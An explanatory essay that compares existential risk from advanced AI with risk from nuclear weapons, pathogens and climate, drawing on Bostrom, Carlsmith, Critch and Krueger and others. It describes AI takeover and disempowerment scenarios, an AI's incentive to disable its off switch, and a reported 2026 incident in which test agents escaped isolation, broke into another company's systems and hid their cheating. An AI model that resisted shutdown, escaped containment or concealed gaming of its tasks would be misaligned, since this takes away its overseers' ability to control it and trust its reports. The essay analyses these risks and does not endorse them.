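# Existential risk from advanced AI and how it differs from general technological risk

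## Existential risk and the ways a technology can cause it

Existential risk from advanced AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. People also see existential risk in nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, where the danger comes from how people use them, from accidents, and from pressure on governments and firms to take chances. Researchers who worry about AI expect the same dangers from it, but they also think humanity's future could come to depend on what the machines themselves do, which nobody claims about bombs or viruses. Experts disagree about how likely this is and whether it makes AI risk really different from other technological risk. Judging these questions requires understanding how a technology can endanger humanity without such machines.

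### What makes a catastrophe existential

The simplest way to compare risks is to multiply the probability of each by the loss it would cause. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths gives an expected loss of a thousand lives. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) separates a risk's scope (how many people it affects) from its intensity (how badly it affects each of them). He calls a harm endurable if its victims can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples their prospects for good. Existential risks are both global and terminal. By comparison, the theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable.

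Probability here means a reasonable degree of belief on the evidence available, so a risk can be real at the time even if the disaster later proves to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the bomb's designers worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physics rules this out, but there was room for doubt then, and Bostrom therefore counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, adds that the analysis behind a very small probability may itself contain a mistake. Written out:

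P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster | flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a thousand times the calculated figure. This matters mostly for estimates near zero, since an estimate of 50% could be too high or too low.

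A global catastrophe harms people worldwide but leaves humanity able to recover. Bostrom's 2002 examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. Humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's original definition covers any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and his 2013 version specifies that the extinction is premature and the potential is for desirable development. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, compares these wordings with the shorter one in philosopher Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Most of the potential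 must be gone, with very little remaining, but a case can still qualify if there is a faint hope of recovery.

Convergence Analysis also asks writers to distinguish existential risk from existential catastrophe, which they often fail to do. One published model of laboratory pandemics gives each pandemic a one-in-ten-thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", and reviewers could not tell for certain whether this meant a chance of extinction or a chance of creating a risk of extinction.

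A disaster that kills billions is not an existential catastrophe if humanity can recover. Bostrom justifies drawing the line at recovery with an argument from Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a greater difference between the two wars, because the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and only total destruction would forfeit all of that time. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people were alive at any time over those billion years, each living about a century, there would be 10^16 lives.

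This reasoning rests on an ethical premise that not everybody accepts. If the goodness of the world is the sum of welfare over all the lives in it, early extinction is an enormous loss. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that this conclusion is much less clear if an outcome is bad only when it is bad for somebody, or if preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. Some writers think human extinction would be a net gain because of what humans do to other animals. Greaves expects that people who hold such views would still want a word for a permanent worldwide tyranny. Bostrom offers reasons for concern that don't depend on adding up welfare, including Robert Adams's idea that people owe some loyalty to the shared project of a human future.

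Critics in the humanities object to Bostrom's ranking of risks. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that the ranking puts violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category and by definition excludes genocide from existential risk, because genocide strikes only a part of humanity. Bostrom had written that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, and his grid marks genocide as terminal for its victims. The objection has force against anyone who treats "existential" as another word for "important", but it does not show that the distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable losses is a bad one.

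### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Extinction alone would be a poor definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves notes that every species ends eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, and that replacement by equally intelligent and sentient descendants need not be a loss. Some futures in which people survive also look about as bad as extinction. She mentions a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, and an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Ord distinguishes three permanent outcomes: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is stuck in a terrible form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses slightly different categories, namely extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and sets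 out what someone would have to show to establish each.

Extinction means that no humans remain, so a disaster that killed several billion people would fall short of it. Human populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. Anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction therefore has to explain how the last groups would die and why they could not adapt. Showing that it would destroy the world's institutions is not enough.

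Irreversible collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to rebuild an adequate civilisation. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, and the recovered society need not resemble the old one. Bostrom thinks one should expect rebuilding even after a complete collapse, so the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts that it will not happen.

Disempowerment differs from other existential catastrophes because it can happen without visible damage. Humanity loses meaningful influence over its own future, perhaps while people remain numerous and well off. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual version in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take decisions back. The loss has to be permanent, so delegation and dependence alone are not enough, since people often delegate while keeping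 the power to revise the arrangement. Disempowerment overlaps with Ord's unrecoverable dystopia, though a dystopia can also have human rulers, and a disempowered humanity might be comfortable. Convergence Analysis makes the related point that an existential catastrophe need not look like a catastrophe. Ord compares such a case with parents who choose not to educate a child, where nobody suffers immediately but the long-term harm may already be done.

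An estimate of existential risk can be split into two parts that are added together. The first is the chance of a global catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity then fails to recover from it. The second is the chance of an existential outcome without an acute disaster. As an illustration, if a global catastrophe had a 20% chance and humanity would recover from 95% of such events, the first part would be 1%. Evidence that a technology could do worldwide damage bears only on the chance of a catastrophe. The chance of recovery and the chance of an existential outcome without an acute disaster need separate arguments.

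Permanence is the hardest part to verify. Greaves observes that people living just after a totalitarian takeover could never be sure it would last. Partly for this reason, she leans towards a definition based on expected value, under which an event counts if it removes most of the value the future could reasonably be predicted to hold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses permanence to classify losses of control over AI. It calls a loss of control "strict" only if the harm is on the scale of extinction and nobody can contain it, and calls less absolute failures "bounded".

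### The vocabulary of AI

Nearly all current AI is built with machine learning. Developers set up a program with a very large number of adjustable internal values, then run a training process that changes those values until the program's outputs score well. They choose the data and the scoring but do not write out rules for the behaviour they want.

An agent is a system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal and changes its plan when it meets an obstacle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines AI agents similarly and adds that they carry out multi-step tasks, for instance by creating files, acting on the web or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An agent need not be conscious. A program that searches, tests its answer and tries again may be an agent in this sense, but one that answers a question and stops is not.

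From here on, "advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at the tasks that confer power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and that can act on its own plans. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend and misaligned if it does not. In 2002, Bostrom gave an early and deliberately extreme example of misalignment in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

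### Misuse, accident and structural pressure

General technological risk is the danger that a technology that makes no choices of its own will do great harm. People commonly divide it into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that someone uses the technology unethically, most clearly out of malice, and an accident means that a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that these two categories are not enough. Both direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Some technologies do harm earlier in the chain by changing people's incentives.

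Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system in 1914 as an example of what they call structural risk. On one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so the problem fits neither of the usual categories, accident and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose identifying structural risks by imagining that one person had behaved better. If the danger would have been about the same, the cause lies in the situation.

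An event that looks like a simple accident can also have a structural cause. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would have made the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

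Nuclear weapons are dangerous in all of these ways. Misuse requires only that the wrong people be in command. During the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) recounts this along with a long record of dangerous practices and near-accidents, one of which ended in the non-nuclear explosion of a Titan II missile. The structural danger is the arms race, which had produced about 70,000 warheads by 1986. This danger also depends on whether a state's weapons can survive a first strike. A state that can strike back after an attack has little reason to fire first, and strategists credit missile submarines, which were very hard to find, with stabilizing the Cold War from the mid-1960s. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report a worry that AI could undo this by making submarines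 and mobile missiles easier to track. AI could then make nuclear war more likely even if no AI-controlled weapons were used in it.

With engineered pathogens, the risk comes more from misuse and accident. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons. As an example of an accident, Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mouse pests and accidentally created a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work openly, as scientists normally do, which made the information available for anyone to use.

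Climate change is close to a pure structural case. Hardly anyone emits carbon dioxide to do harm, and the engines and power stations mostly work as intended. The damage comes from very many people each doing something useful to them. Bostrom classed moderate warming as endurable. Greaves counts only an extreme version as a possible existential catastrophe, one that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

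The ways a technology can cause existential risk overlap. Bostrom noted in 2002 that engineers could in principle confine nuclear technology to reactors that have no chance of destroying the planet. In practice, he wrote, reactors may be hard to separate from weapons and weapons from arms races, and large arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a constant risk of accidental war. Structural conditions that developed over a long time would contribute to such an accident.

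Official surveys of AI use much the same divisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. That classification is open to question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the risk endogenous, meaning it arises inside the system rather than from an outside user, and recommends that regulators analyse it separately from misuse.

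### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper makes the most general argument that technology as such might ruin civilisation. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and many have been some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, because nobody checked the colours in advance.

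Bostrom illustrates the idea with an alternative history. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have tried to keep the secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, and in time any capable student could have worked it out. A government could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom concludes that many cities would have been destroyed, some by extortionists or nihilists and some by people who only wanted to see what would happen.

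Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for the present state of affairs, in which no state can reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, no authority can reliably settle disputes between states over vital interests, and people have the usual wide range of human motives. Devastation is a lower bar than existential catastrophe and requires the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined death toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, with existential catastrophe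 in place of devastation, but does not pursue it.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people suffice. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act whatever the penalty, which in a population of eight billion comes to more than 8,000 people.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** Only powerful actors can do the damage, but they have strong reasons to. Had submarines been easy to find and missile launches hard to detect, each superpower would have had to fear that the other would fire first, and mutual fear might have been enough to start a war.
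- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** Very many actors each do slight damage because it pays. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions bring 15 or 20 degrees Celsius of warming where the real expectation is about 3. He guesses that a private saving of less than 1% of income would tempt half the world into an action with such consequences.
- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology hides a danger that nobody sees, and even careful and well-coordinated people would go ahead with it. The name refers to a hypothetical form of matter that a physics experiment might set off and that would convert the planet.

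The Castle Bravo test of 1954 shows the sort of mistake that could cause a Type 0 catastrophe, even though this type sounds the most fanciful. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other, and the yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom considers it lucky that they made their error in this calculation rather than in the one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

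Bostrom estimates that halving the number of malicious people would reduce Type 1 risk by only about 5 to 10%. Nobody knows how many such people a future technology would need for civilisation to fall, and he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that one, ten and a hundred are about equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which gives roughly his estimate if the uncertainty spans three to six orders.

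Bostrom's preferred remedies are drastic. He proposes policing that could intercept almost any attempt at mass destruction, probably through constant surveillance of everybody, and a global authority strong enough to restrain states. Such powers could themselves produce a permanent tyranny, which would count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom concedes that a captured world government might end political progress for good, and he declines to say whether the protection would be worth that risk. He also regards the hypothesis as unproven, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The urn analogy understates how much people can foresee and influence. Inventors often have some idea of what they are about to find, and societies can try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, as Bostrom recommends.

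The motives in Bostrom's urn argument are those of terrorists, frightened governments and ordinary consumers, and Type 0 involves no bad motive. The argument does not require a machine with goals, but it can still cover AI. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a race to build superintelligence as a Type 2a vulnerability, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. This explains the decision to launch, but the urn argument does not address what the system does afterwards.

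### How small risks accumulate

A danger that is unlikely in any one year can become likely over a long period. If the chance of catastrophe is r each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − r and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n

| Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
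|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |

At first, the cumulative probability of a catastrophe grows almost in proportion to time, so a risk of 0.1% a year comes to nearly 10% in a century. Later it flattens, because a catastrophe in year 80 adds nothing to the total if one has already happened in year 30.

The formula can also convert a risk over a long period into an annual one. Bostrom cites an estimate, drawn from a dataset of near-misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Spread evenly over the 42 years from the first Soviet bomb in 1949 to 1991, that implies a risk of at least 1.6% a year. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis alone at between a third and a half. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and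 John Mueller, think the probability was very low throughout. The absence of nuclear war cannot settle the dispute, since it is roughly what one would expect if Waltz is right and not very surprising if the higher estimates are. To estimate existential risk, the odds of nuclear war would still have to be multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovered from it.

The record for natural dangers such as asteroids is much longer and therefore more informative. If natural hazards had posed a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, a species would have had less than a one in 10^80 chance of lasting 200,000 years. Humanity has lasted about that long or longer, so the natural risk per century is almost certainly small, although this inference has a known weakness because only survivors can make it. Bostrom finds support for the same conclusion in studies of particular hazards, and stresses that no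 such record exists for threats that humans have only just created.

The number n can also count actors instead of years. If a thousand laboratories each had an independent 0.1% chance of releasing a lethal pathogen, the chance of at least one release would be 63%. That result depends heavily on independence. Laboratories that follow the same safety manual may fail together or not at all, and a near-miss in one year often makes people more careful in the next. The assumption of a constant r matters even more over long periods. If the annual risk starts at 1% and then shrinks by a twentieth every year, the total risk over all future years is only about 18%. Catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the annual risk doesn't fall fast enough, which depends on what people do about it.

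### Who decides

In all of these cases people make the decisions, and the technology carries them out or fails to. A head of state decides whether to order a launch. Scientists approved the Castle Bravo test because of a wrong assumption about lithium, and engineers at Uber switched off a brake. The railway timetables of 1914 narrowed the choices open to ministers and generals, but they still made the decisions. Climate warming also results from a great many human choices, though no single person's choice makes much difference.

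A pathogen comes closest to an exception, because once released it spreads and mutates without further human decisions. But it cannot plan. A virus cannot work out what a quarantine is for and look for a way to get it lifted. The usual remedies for dangerous technologies therefore target people and what they can obtain. They include screening and deterrence for potential malicious users, better testing for engineers, controls on materials such as enriched uranium, and treaties for states that would otherwise race.

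## What sets advanced AI apart from other dangerous technologies

Screening, deterrence, export controls and treaties protect the world only to the extent that people determine what a technology does. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that almost any technology can do harm in the wrong hands, but that superintelligence adds a new problem because "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself".

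The claim is that an AI system's own choice of actions would be one of the causes of the catastrophe. One can test this with a version of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's thought experiment in which the system, rather than a person, chooses a different action while its makers, its users and the political situation stay the same. If the catastrophe would then not have happened, the system's choice was one of its causes.

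People's choices would also be causes, since people trained and deployed the system, and competition may have hurried them. The claim is about causes rather than blame, so the machine need not be hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intention, since a badly specified objective can also produce it.

The claim covers only part of the existential risk from AI, because AI can also contribute to a catastrophe in the ways that other technologies do. The total is a sum:

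P(existential catastrophe from AI) = P(one in which only people's choices matter) + P(one in which the system's choices matter as well)

Advanced AI could cause harm because people misuse it or because it pursues goals of its own. Bombs and pathogens do not pose the second risk. Evidence about one risk may be of little use in assessing the other. For example, an experiment on whether chatbots help novices grow viruses bears mainly on misuse.

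### From Butler to Bostrom

The worry that machines could come to dominate people predates the computer. In June 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He described machinery as a new kingdom of life in which usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays among animals. Butler expected machines to become the superior race, and man to become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought they would probably treat people well, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He still called for the destruction of every machine, and wrote that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

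Butler's machines hardly choose anything. He argues that they are gaining ground because more people every day spend their lives tending them, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a revolt. He expects machines to treat people kindly because they need people to maintain and reproduce them, but that reason would disappear once machines could do both themselves.

In 1951 the computer scientist Alan Turing cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* and argued that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Machines would not die, could talk to each other to "sharpen their wits", and would before long outstrip human powers of thought. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, credits two later writers with the next steps in the argument. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote that the danger lay in the difficulty of giving a machine the purpose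 that people really have. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, though Good's explosion requires much more than that.

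Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, grouped intelligent robots with nanotechnology and engineered plagues in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), mainly because all of them might copy themselves, so that one release could grow beyond anyone's control. Self-replication is dangerous, but classifying technologies by it puts robots in the same category as viruses and leaves out the machine's ability to think, which had worried Turing.

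Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, wrote a 2008 chapter on AI's place among global risks. He warned against reading human psychology into machines, which can lead people to assume either that a clever machine will crave power or that it will naturally come to share human morals. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the best-known version of the case, beginning with a comparison between humans and gorillas.

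### The gorilla comparison

Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to capabilities that human brains have and other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom argues that if machines surpassed people in general intelligence, humanity's fate could come to depend on the machines in the same way. Russell makes the point more harshly in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, writing that chimpanzees and other species survive only because humans allow it.

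Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet people control the future of gorillas. This control does not depend on hatred, since people who clear a forest for farmland usually have nothing against the gorillas in it. The comparison therefore supports the claim that one kind of agent can come to control another kind's future through superior abilities, without setting out to do so. It fits disempowerment better than extinction, because gorillas still exist and some people work hard to preserve them.

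The analogy with human control over other species has several weaknesses as evidence about AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the version that uses chimpanzees. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A gap in intelligence is evidently not enough by itself. Humans also have limited control over other species, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for the control they do have. A person alone in a forest has little power over the local apes. People became dominant by living in large groups and passing on tools and knowledge over many generations.

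Carlsmith answers this last point by noting that artificial agents could also form groups and use technology, and that much of their power would come from their skill with technology. He adds that the gap between AI and humans could grow wide because the skull and the body's energy supply limit the size of a brain, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. This is a good reply to the view that culture explains everything, but it leaves open how large a gap would be needed.

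A more basic weakness of the gorilla analogy is that gorillas did not design humans. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) notes that the human line arose by pure chance about 10 million years ago, from apes that were also the ancestors of gorillas, whereas people are developing AI on purpose. Bostrom accepts this and says humanity's one advantage is that "we get to make the first move". Because AI is designed, its motives may also differ from ours. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public speakers' arguments about AI risk, records one speaker's view that evolved minds acquired self-preservation and competitive instincts because these helped them survive. In a machine, self-preservation would depend on the design.

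How much it helps that humans design AI depends on how well designers control what they make. Developers have much less control over an AI system than a carpenter has over a chair, because they find out how the system behaves only after training it. They still have much more control than ancestral apes had over the evolution of humans. The gorilla comparison doesn't show where developers fall between these two cases, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe.

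Carlsmith also remarks that the basic worry would apply in similar ways to new biological agents, human or non-human. If a laboratory bred an animal species that could plan better than people, almost the same reasoning would apply. The worry depends on an agent's capability and its ability to choose, whatever it is made of.

### Prepotent AI and human fragility

A technology might also become unstoppable without outwitting anybody. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed that they should. A technology can meet this definition even if people can influence the direction of the change.

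This concept does not rely on superintelligence or on the assumption that AI systems behave like rational agents. Several narrower abilities might be enough to pose an existential risk. An AI that outdid the world's scientists and engineers combined could expand its operations in ways people could not stop, much as other animals cannot stop human industry. A system that copied itself and used up resources quickly enough would resemble a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent organism because it only has to get past the immune system. Skill at manipulation might also be enough if it led nations to hand over control of their resources.

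An AI system could become prepotent after its release without anyone intending it. Critch and Krueger imagine one group that deploys an AI to manage a machine-learning service. The AI lacks an ability it would need to be prepotent. Another group then publishes an open-source algorithm, which the deployed system learns about and uses to gain the missing ability. Neither group has built an unstoppable system by itself or tried to make the combination safe.

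Prepotence describes a technology's power and does not by itself imply that people would die. Critch and Krueger connect the two with what they call the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only if machines keep them alive. A prepotent technology would by definition change the Earth in ways that people could not stop, and if the changes accumulated, they could eventually violate one of these requirements. Each particular way of making the planet uninhabitable is unlikely, but there are many of them. If survival depended on 20 conditions and the transformation had an independent 5% chance of violating each, the chance that it would violate at least one would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

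Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent system deployed without any effort to make it safe would probably leave the Earth unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily chosen planet would be. This argument depends heavily on the choice being arbitrary, and developers will not pick an AI at random from all possible systems. They build products for customers who need a habitable planet, and they train them largely on human writing, so the systems they produce are a very unusual sample. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on the sample and that coordinated effort would improve it. They leave open how much effort would suffice, and cite two bodies of research that point in opposite directions. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that catastrophic failures are normal in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled. Researchers who study highly reliable organisations have found that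 well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident.

Prepotence and agency are separate properties. A self-copying machine with no ability to plan could be prepotent, and it could kill everyone without choosing anything. Its makers would have lost control much as scientists do when a virus escapes. Current AI agents choose actions but are nowhere near prepotent. The argument for existential risk is strongest for a system that has both properties, because its choices could then keep people from regaining control.

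### Three tests for agency

Agents choose their actions and revise their plans, which suggests three tests for whether a hazard comes from a system's own agency. The first is whether the system or its user selects the harmful act, and the second is whether the system plans around countermeasures. The third is whether the danger would continue without the user, as we would expect if the system's choices contribute something that the user's choices do not.

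A system selects an act if several were available and nobody had specified which to take. A thermostat carries out the final step of turning on the heating, but it doesn't select when to do so, because the person who set the rule has already decided that. If a person chooses an end and leaves the means to a machine, both have selected something.

**Countermeasures.** Safety engineers often multiply the failure rates of separate barriers. If each of two barriers fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in ten thousand. This works for hazards such as floods and metal fatigue. But a hazard that can plan, as an advanced AI might, can look for weak points and act when both barriers are down, just as a burglar can wait for a night when the alarm is off and the guard is asleep. The calculated figure can then be much too low, and a measure that has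 worked may stop working because the hazard has adapted to it. Russell gives an elementary example in Scientific American. A robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is switched off. This incentive requires only a goal and enough understanding to see what the switch does, not a survival instinct.

The **removal** test is whether the harm continues if the user dies, repents or loses interest while the machine keeps running. If the harm stops, arresting or persuading people is a workable remedy; otherwise, someone has to act on the machine. Continued harm does not establish agency, since a forest fire also keeps burning after the arsonist is gone. The test becomes informative when a hazard has already met the other two.

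| Case | Who selects the harmful act? | Does it plan around countermeasures? | Would removing the user stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor meltdown | Nobody, though people may err | No | No |
| Evolving pathogen | Nobody, or whoever releases it | No, it adapts blindly | No |
| Automated missile launch | The people who set the rule | No | No |
| Computer worm | Its author | Only as its author foresaw | No |
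| Corporation | Its people, jointly | Yes | Not if only one person goes |
| Terrorist advised by AI | The terrorist, perhaps with AI choosing the means | Partly | Usually |
| Dictator kept in power by AI | The dictator sets the aim and AI picks many acts | Yes, on his behalf | It depends on the system's orders |
| AI agent that defies its operator | The AI agent | Yes, if it is able to | No |

### The hard cases

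A nuclear reactor is easy to distinguish from advanced AI because it cannot choose between actions. Its fuel keeps producing heat by radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops, so a meltdown can get worse if the operators walk away. But if engineers install a better cooling pump, the reactor will not look for a way to disable it.

A pathogen can seem to work around our defenses deliberately. A drug may stop working some time after doctors introduce it, because random mutations produce many variants of a bacterium and the drug kills all but the resistant ones. This process can defeat the efforts of very clever people, so a hazard can be deadly without agency. But it works only by trial, so a bacterium cannot prepare for a drug it has never been exposed to.

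A missile system that fires automatically when its sensors report an attack may launch after every commander is dead. Its designers intended this and chose the launch in advance when they wrote the rule. A launch caused by a false alarm would be an accident. It is less clear that people chose the launch if the designers replace the fixed rule with a trained system that weighs the evidence and decides whether an attack is under way. People have then delegated the judgement that leads to the launch, but the system still has no goal of its own to protect and no reason to resist an engineer who disconnects it.

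Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, can also outlast the people who release them. An ordinary worm tries only the methods of entry its author gave it, and fails if none of them works. If the same worm were connected to a language model that examined each failure and wrote a new method, it could work around countermeasures its author had never heard of. The author would still have chosen to attack, but would no longer know how the worm was getting in or, perhaps, whom it was attacking.

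Corporations are the strongest candidate for a powerful artificial agent that predates advanced AI. A company pursues goals, looks for loopholes in regulations that get in its way, and survives the departure of any one employee, including the chief executive. But it acts through people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike, and who need the same air and water as everybody else. If all of them left, the company would do nothing. These restraints weaken as a company hands its decisions to AI systems, and because this can happen one department at a time, there may be no single moment at which people stop running the company. *TASRA* classifies most harms from AI by what the technology's creators intended, but has a separate type for harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible. That type would include harm arising from interactions among many partly automated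 companies.

In the case of the terrorist, a person decides to kill and the AI supplies knowledge. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as harm without autonomous misalignment, because the system follows its instructions and makes a user who already intends harm more capable. Arresting the terrorist usually ends the threat. In September 2026, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a case in which the AI would choose the act. He said that many scientists already discuss possible experiments with AI systems, and that an AI could persuade some of them to make and release a lethal virus. Humans would carry out the attack in both cases, but deterring malicious people would achieve little in Larsen's because the scientists would not be malicious.

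A dictator who uses AI to watch the population and break up opposition is misusing it, even if the AI does exactly what he intends and so is, in the terms used here, aligned with its user. The system may still choose thousands of actions itself, such as whom to arrest and which rumour to spread, and it may anticipate the opposition's plans better than any secret police could. The result of the removal test depends on whom the system obeys. If it obeys whoever holds office, the regime may end with the dictator, as many have. If he has ordered it to enforce his rules for ever and to let nobody change the order, his death would not end the catastrophe he caused, because the system's choices would make it permanent.

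The clearest example of AI acting as an agent in its own right is a system that defies its operator, and a minor case has already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, but some found unexpected ways to communicate with each other and gained access to the internet. Some tried to hide that they were cheating on their tasks. The agents selected the harmful acts themselves. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone and realised what had happened only afterwards. People contributed too, since some tasks were flawed and impossible to complete without cheating. The damage was far from catastrophic, and the agents had not escaped human control.

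### Why the line is one of degree

Each test allows intermediate answers. Telling an AI agent to send a particular email leaves it almost nothing to decide. Telling it to find customers leaves it a lot to decide, and telling it to make the company succeed leaves it nearly everything. Foresight also varies, from a program that retries a failed step to one that expects an inspection next week. The share of the risk that comes from a system's own choices need not be all or nothing, and in principle one could measure it. Suppose a deployment carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, but would carry only 1% if the system took no step that a person had not specified. Four of the five percentage points then depend on the system's choices. Nobody can yet measure such figures for a real deployment.

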